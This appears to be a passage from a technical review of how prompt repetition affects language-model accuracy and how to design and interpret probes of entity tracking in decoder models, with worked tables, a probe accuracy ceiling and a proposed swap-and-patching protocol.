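Access to the question may therefore help little on ordinary reading tests. It also doesn't let one part of a passage attend to a later part, as a full copy does. The study could have missed a small benefit, because with 500 questions a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points. On SQuAD, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 already scored 98% or 99%, so they had almost no room to improve.

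### Other ways a copy can help

A second copy also brings the facts closer to the answer. Yu and colleagues varied the position of the relevant documents in a long context and found that repetition helped most when they were near the middle, where Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini otherwise did worst. A second copy could help there because it is nearer the end, even if its hidden states were no richer than those in the first.

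The extra positions may also give the model room for computation. In tests with images, Zhang and colleagues placed a blank white picture between two copies of the question. Compared with two copies alone, this raised average reasoning scores by 1.6 points in MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 0.9 in Gemma-3-12B, but by only 0.1 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Further tests showed that the first two models had stored information about the answer in the hidden states of the blank picture.

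Text filler helped much less. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B could attend only to a block of spaces and a short cue, the information held in the spaces raised accuracy by 41 points. But adding the spaces to an ordinary prompt improved reasoning by only 0.2 points. This result and the padding result of Leviathan and colleagues make extra computation an unlikely explanation for most of the gains on text.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the number of tokens fixed and changed only the order, comparing "image, image, question, question" with "image, question, image, question". The repeated image can attend to the question only in the second order, where it follows the question. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was higher in the second order, by 0.3 points for MiniCPM-o 4.5, 0.5 for Gemma-3-12B and 1.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

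The first order also beat two copies of the question with a single image, by 0.6 points in MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 0.5 in Gemma-3-12B. So about half or more of the second image's benefit in these two models did not depend on its access to the question, while in Qwen2.5-VL-32B the entire benefit depended on that access. The exact shares are uncertain because the differences are small.

With PartRep, the selective method of Widjaja and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B reached 68.3%, almost as high as with a full copy, even though 85% of the prompt's tokens never get a second hidden state. Gains of this size evidently do not require a richer version of the entire text.

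Repeating the hard-to-predict tokens that PartRep selects helped much more than repeating random or easily predicted ones. This is further evidence against extra length as the explanation. PartRep introduces its list with "Pay attention to these key tokens:", so it may work partly by emphasis. In Llama 3.2-3B, repeating whole words instead of the fragments produced by the tokenizer raised accuracy on a science test from 61.5% to 64.6%, and adding one word on each side raised it to 66.0%.

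### Repetition when the model reasons first

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repetition was significantly better in 5 of 28 tests, worse in 1 and neither in 22. Zhang and colleagues found a similar decline when they allowed Qwen2.5-32B to reason:

| Benchmark | Direct answer, one copy | Direct answer, two copies | Reasoning allowed, one copy | Reasoning allowed, two copies |
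|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 93.8% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| GSM8K | 39.8% | 47.3% | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| MATH-500 | 40.0% | 44.4% | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 20.5% | 22.2% | 48.4% | 49.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.7% | 57.9% | 68.8% | 69.1% |

The average gain from repeating the prompt fell from 3.1 points to 0.7. GSM8K left almost no room for improvement, but on OlympiadBench the model gained only 0.7 points even though it still got more than half the problems wrong. Reasoning helped far more than repetition on every benchmark except OpenBookQA.

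The decline fits the causal mask explanation, because written reasoning often restates the prompt, so a second copy may add little. Step-by-step reasoning also shrank the order effect that Ok and Lee measured, cutting the gap between putting the passage first and putting it last from 14.7 points to 7.5 in the open models, and from 11.8 to 2.0 in Gemini 3 Flash.

But the gains don't always disappear when a model reasons first. Yu and colleagues found that a second copy of the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's average score by 4.6 points when it answered directly and by 0.6 when it reasoned first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gain fell only from 8.4 points to 6.0, mostly because repetition still added 35 points on the four-document comparison questions. A weaker model may fail to bring the right documents together even when it writes out its steps.

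Repeating images also remains useful when the model writes out its reasoning. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, repeating the image and question added 1.3 points without reasoning and 1.4 with it. Written reasoning produces only text, so it cannot create new hidden states for the image itself.

### Tests in which something changes

Most of these results do not involve entity updates. In the documents, passages and lists of names, no later text changes an earlier fact, and the multiple-choice tests mainly measure knowledge. The results show that a second copy of the prompt can help a model combine or find facts, which is only part of what revising an entity's state requires.

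The clearest exception is one of Xu and colleagues' symbolic tasks. A coin starts heads up, several people flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. Each flip changes the coin's state, but the answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

| Model | Direct answer, read once | Direct answer, read twice | Step by step, read once | Step by step, read twice |
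|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 49.8% | 52.4% | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.0% | 57.2% | 88.8% | 95.2% |

With two possible answers, guessing would be right about half the time. The test seems to have had 500 questions, judging by the scores, and guessing could easily reach 54% on a test of that size. So even with the question repeated, text-davinci-003 showed no clear ability to track the coin without written steps, and GPT-3.5 showed little.

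The gains with written steps are more convincing, since re-reading removed more than half of each model's errors. But a model that writes out its steps can record the state of the coin after every flip. The second copy may have helped it list the flips accurately without improving how its hidden states track them. On GSM8K, Xu and colleagues found that models reused more of the question's wording in their written reasoning after re-reading, which fits this interpretation.

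Maths word problems also describe changes, such as someone buying or giving away objects. Qwen2.5-32B's 7.5-point gain on GSM8K might partly reflect better tracking of these changes. But the benchmark also includes many other problems, and a wrong answer can come from an arithmetic error as easily as from a missed change.

A search of preprints found no study that repeats the prompt in Kim and Schuster's box task or a similar entity-tracking test. The closest result for overwritten values is in *When Context Changes*, where the prompts restated only the current value.

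The box task would suit a direct test of why repeating the prompt helps. Tang and colleagues already report accuracy by the number of operations that affect the queried box, but only for prompts given once. If a second copy of the prompt works mainly by bringing facts closer to the answer, it should also help with boxes that no operation touches. If it helps the model revise outdated states, the gain should be larger for boxes whose contents change, and larger than the gain from padding of the same length.

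## What probes at individual mentions can and cannot show

To study updates, a researcher can train a per-mention probe on the hidden state at "peach" to predict where the peach is at the end of the text, then measure its accuracy. In a decoder, the position of the mention limits how accurate any such probe can be, and the researcher can calculate this limit before training one.

### The accuracy ceiling

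Let *S* be the entity's state at the end of the text and $g(h_i)$ the probe's guess from the hidden state at position *i*. The prefix fixes the hidden state, so it also fixes the guess. Among texts with the same prefix, the guess is right only as often as one particular final state occurs, and no state occurs more often than the likeliest one. Averaging over prefixes gives

$$P\big(g(h_i)=S\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_s P\big(S=s\mid x_1,\dots,x_i\big)\Big].$$

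This ceiling holds at every layer, for models of any size and probes of any complexity. It is closely related to the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot add information. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used that rule to show that the hidden states of BERT, a model that reads in both directions, contain no more information about a word's grammatical role than the sentence does. In a decoder, the same argument applies to the prefix instead of the whole sentence.

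Suppose the peach is equally likely to start in any of seven boxes. With probability 0.4, the instruction then moves it to one of the other six at random. Otherwise, the instruction moves the apple. Just after the text names the peach's first box, that box has a 60% chance of being the final one, and each of the others has about a 6.7% chance. The best guess is the starting box, which is wrong exactly when the peach moves, so a probe at that point can be at most 60% accurate.

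| Token in the peach example | Ceiling | Best strategy, peach stays | Best strategy, peach moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| first "peach" (position 2) | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| "1" of Box 1 (position 6) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| "peach" or "apple" in the instruction (position 17) | 66.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| number of the new box (position 20) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At position 17, the prefix shows whether the peach is about to move but not where, so the probe's prediction is a guess among six boxes.

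A probe at position 6 could get some of the moved peaches right by sometimes predicting another box. But it has no information about which peaches will move, so it would lose accuracy on those that stay. If *a* is its expected accuracy on peaches that stay, its expected accuracy on those that move is (1 − *a*)/6. A probe that is right for 70% of the peaches that stay should be right for 5% of those that move. A score of 20% on the moved peaches in a large test would suggest a mistake in the experiment, such as reading the wrong token.

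### Why early results mislead

A probe at position 6 has the same maximum accuracy whether the model tracks the peach perfectly or ignores every instruction. The probe's failure to find the new location there therefore can't distinguish between these two models.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested probes on lists where each entity comes just before its value. After they subtracted the average vector for each place in the list, probes at the entity token identified the entity every time, but identified its value in only 1.7% to 5.4% of cases, with chance at 4%. At the query position, probes recovered the value in 51% to 86% of cases across five models. The entity tokens cannot reflect values that come after them, so the low accuracy there does not show that the models failed to record the assignments.

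A high score can be just as misleading if most entities never change, as in the beaker study, where trivial cases accounted for nearly all the probe's success. Kim and Schuster also point out that some facts in the study's text-based games are the same in every game. For example, the chest drawer is always in the bedroom, so a probe can learn this from its training labels without using anything the model computed from the text.

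Changes can be predictable too. If the peach moved 70% of the time and always went to the next box, the best guess at position 6 would be the next box. A probe that made this guess would be right whenever the peach moved, even though the hidden state it reads comes before the move.

The beaker data has a similar shortcut. According to Kim and Schuster, 62.7% of the beakers ended as they began, and 24.9% started with liquid and ended up empty. Always guessing "empty" would therefore be right for about 67% of the beakers that changed, compared with 55% for the BART probe, although it would do very badly on the unchanged ones.

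### Separate scores and identical prefixes

Scores for changed and unchanged entities should therefore appear side by side, each with its own baseline. A combined score can rank two models in the opposite order from their scores on changed entities. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Llama-7B answered 28.67% of the box questions correctly, and a version fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 27.55%. The original model was better on boxes that no operation had affected (97.93% against 89.33%), but the fine-tuned model was slightly better on the affected boxes (5.85% against 4.34%). Neither model beat random guessing on the affected boxes, so the combined scores mostly reflect copying from the opening description.

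A box can also end up with its original contents after several operations. Kim and Schuster therefore plot results separately for boxes whose final contents differ from their initial contents and for boxes where the two are the same.

Comparing texts with identical prefixes gives a stricter test, because it also rules out success by predicting the change. One text might contain "Move the peach to Box 3" and the other "Move the peach to Box 5", with every earlier token the same. Before the final number, a probe must give the same answer for both texts, so it can be right about at most one of them. If a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right, every probe scores 0% before the texts diverge. From the differing number onward, the score can reach 100%.

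The pairs also help catch software errors. If the hidden states differ by more than rounding error before the texts diverge, there is a mistake in the tokenization or the code. Both texts in a pair should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe may be tested on an opening it was trained on.

### Labels that match the probed point

A probe at position 6 could be trained to predict either the peach's current location or its final one. The maximum accuracy for the current location is 100%, so failure would suggest that the model had not linked the peach to Box 1 in a form the probe can read. Using the final location as the label would test forecasting instead.

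*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses labels of the first kind. In one task, a model reads a string of zeros and ones, and the label at each position is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, which later digits can't change.

Mismatched labels can also change which position seems most informative. Tang and colleagues' probes for removal marks seemed to work better at the box number than at the object. This was largely because the texts included moves, and a move's correct label is not yet settled at the object. Without the moves, the probe at the object was almost perfect, and accuracy at the box number fell considerably. The near-perfect score may partly reflect the wording, since "Put" or "Remove" comes before the object and largely determines the label.

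### How an 88% score can hide a poor probe

Tang and colleagues probed CodeLlama-13B at the box numbers in operations. The probes found only 29% of the objects in the boxes, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were there. But the probes' accuracy on the objects mentioned in the text was 88%.

These figures are compatible because most objects are not in the box in question. A made-up set of 1,000 judgments shows how:

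| | Object is in the box | Object is not in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Probe answers "present" | 13 | 87 |
| Probe answers "not present" | 32 | 868 |

The probe finds 13 of the 45 objects that are present, or 29%, and 13 of its 100 "present" answers are right. It still gets 881 of 1,000 answers right, nearly all of them "not present." Always answering "not present" would get 955 right. Always giving that answer is more accurate than using a probe whenever fewer than half of the probe's "present" answers are right.

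Accuracy also hid differences between positions and between models. Probes at the final "the" found far more of the objects than probes at the operations and were right far more often when they reported one, but their accuracy was only one point higher, at 89%. Llama-3.1-70B's probes at the operations had lower accuracy than CodeLlama-13B's (85%), but found more of the objects and had slightly better precision.

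Balanced accuracy averages a probe's accuracy on each label, so a common label can't dominate the result. In the made-up example, balanced accuracy is about 60%, and chance is 50%. Jiang reports both measures for the task of counting open brackets in code, because they differ by up to 55 percentage points.

### Averages over several mentions

Some probes average an entity's hidden states over all its mentions. Li and colleagues did this in their main test on text-based games. Their probe got every fact about the situation right in 48.7% of cases for BART and 53.8% for T5, about 6 and 5 percentage points less than when it used only the last mention. For BART, even using only the first mention worked slightly better than averaging.

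Averaging is a bigger problem in a decoder, because mentions before an update cannot reflect it. A linear probe's score for each box is the average of the scores it would give the separate mentions:

$$W\bar h+b=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(Wh_j+b\right).$$

A probe that averages hidden states across mentions can fail even when one hidden state encodes the right answer. If three mentions of the peach before the move each favour Box 1, they can outweigh one later mention that favours Box 3 equally strongly. When the probe succeeds, the information may come from a single mention, and the score doesn't show which.

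*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) follows a model's written reasoning with probes that use only the most recent sentences, which avoids a similar problem. Averaging over everything written so far would mix early and late steps and introduce a bias related to position.

### Values and addresses

A probe trained to predict the final box can also miss the role of an early hidden state that later tokens use only as an address. Training the probe to read an address instead would not show whether the model uses that address. Order of mention, for example, could serve as an address, but it is easy to read from hidden states either way. In seven of the eight models that Ravulapalli and Chadha examined, an entity's place in the list accounted for at least 98% of the variation among the entity tokens' hidden states.

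They instead propose intervening by swapping either an entity's address or a later representation of its value, after predicting which answer should change. The other answers should stay the same. Swaps from unrelated texts and other changes of similar size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

### A protocol for a decoder

The following test applies these points to a single swap. Each text opens with seven sentences that put one object in each of seven boxes, such as "The peach is in Box 1. The apple is in Box 2." The peach always comes first, so that no earlier sentence can narrow down its box, and the boxes are mentioned in random order. The text then describes a swap between the contents of two randomly chosen boxes and ends with a question about a randomly chosen box, which may be one of those two. If the question were always about the peach's box, a probe could read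 the answer from the question.

A swap is useful here because it leaves exactly one object in every box, so every question has a one-word answer. The instruction also doesn't name the peach, so the model has to combine the instruction with the opening.

The peach's box is part of the swap in two sevenths of the texts, which gives these ceilings for its final location:

| Token to probe | Ceiling | Best strategy, moved peaches | Use |
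|---|---|---|---|
| first "peach" | 14.3% | 14.3% | check for errors |
| number of its first box | 71.4% | 0% | test whether the model has linked the peach to its current box |
| first box number in the swap | 73.8% | 8.3% | check for errors |
| second box number and full stop | 100% | 100% | test for eager computation |
| box number in the question and final "the" | 100% | 100% | test for lazy computation |

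Researchers should train a separate probe for each layer at each position, using the peach's current location as the label wherever the text has already given it. They should choose the best layer on one set of texts and report its score on another. At the final "the", they should score questions about the peach's box separately from questions about other boxes, because a model that works out contents only when needed may do so only for the box in the question.

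The simplest baseline predicts the starting box, which is right 71.4% of the time overall but never for a moved peach. Another predicts one of the two boxes in the swap. It ignores the opening and is still right for half of the moved peaches, but for none of those that stay. A probe must do well on both groups to show that the hidden state combines the opening with the swap. *Conditional probing* (2021) generalizes this comparison by measuring how much a hidden state adds to what a baseline already explains. Here, the baseline could be the starting box.

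A network with random weights and control labels are also useful comparisons. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on labels that only the probe could have learned. If it does nearly as well on these, its score on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they had learned more than position.

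Researchers disagree somewhat about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate one available because it gives the best estimate of how much information a hidden state contains. That is the right choice for testing a ceiling on that information. After the second box number, however, the prefix determines the answer, and a powerful probe might work out the swap itself from separate facts in the hidden state. A linear probe with good baselines is more informative about whether the model has already worked out the swap.

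If the probes can read the new location at the swap, patching should test whether the model uses it. The original text puts the peach in Box 1 and the apple in Box 2, swaps Boxes 1 and 3, and asks what Box 3 contains. The researcher replaces the keys and values of the whole swap sentence with those from a second text and leaves the opening unchanged. The swap sentence has the same words in both texts, so any change in the answer must come from what the model added to it from the opening. Two choices of second text separate a stored value from a stored address:

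| Opening of the second text | Answer if the swap sentence supplies the object | Answer if it supplies the object's place in the list | Answer if it supplies neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pear" replaces "peach" | pear | peach | peach |
| the peach starts in Box 2 and the apple in Box 1 | apple | apple | peach |

The test should use only texts that the model answers correctly without patching. As a control, the second text can differ only in an object that the swap doesn't move, in which case patching should leave the answer unchanged. Questions about boxes outside the swap are also useful because most of the second texts don't change those boxes' contents, so a change in the answers would suggest general disruption.

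If the answer stays "peach" with both second texts, the model may be retrieving the fruit directly from the opening, as Oh and Demberg's experiments suggest. But the model may also have a copy at the swap that it doesn't need. The reverse experiment can help distinguish these cases. It replaces the opening's keys and values with those from the pear text and keeps the original ones at the swap. An answer of "pear" would show that the opening supplies the fruit's identity.

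Erasing what the probe reads is a common alternative to patching, but the erasure may not work. Jiang removed the direction that a probe used and then trained a new probe on the altered hidden states. In one case, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after. This can happen if a hidden state stores the same value in two places, since erasing one copy leaves the other, and the model may use either. A change in the model's answers, or the lack of one, therefore does not show whether the model needed the information.

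Jiang therefore kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance, or until a set limit. Two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy as a result, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Erasing one direction did the most damage at different layers from those where probes worked best, so a researcher should not test only the layer with the best probe.

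Erasing the removal mark at the box number changed nothing in CodeLlama-13B. This is good evidence that the model doesn't use the mark there only if a newly trained probe can no longer find the mark after the erasure. Even then, the mark could remain in a form that linear probes cannot detect.
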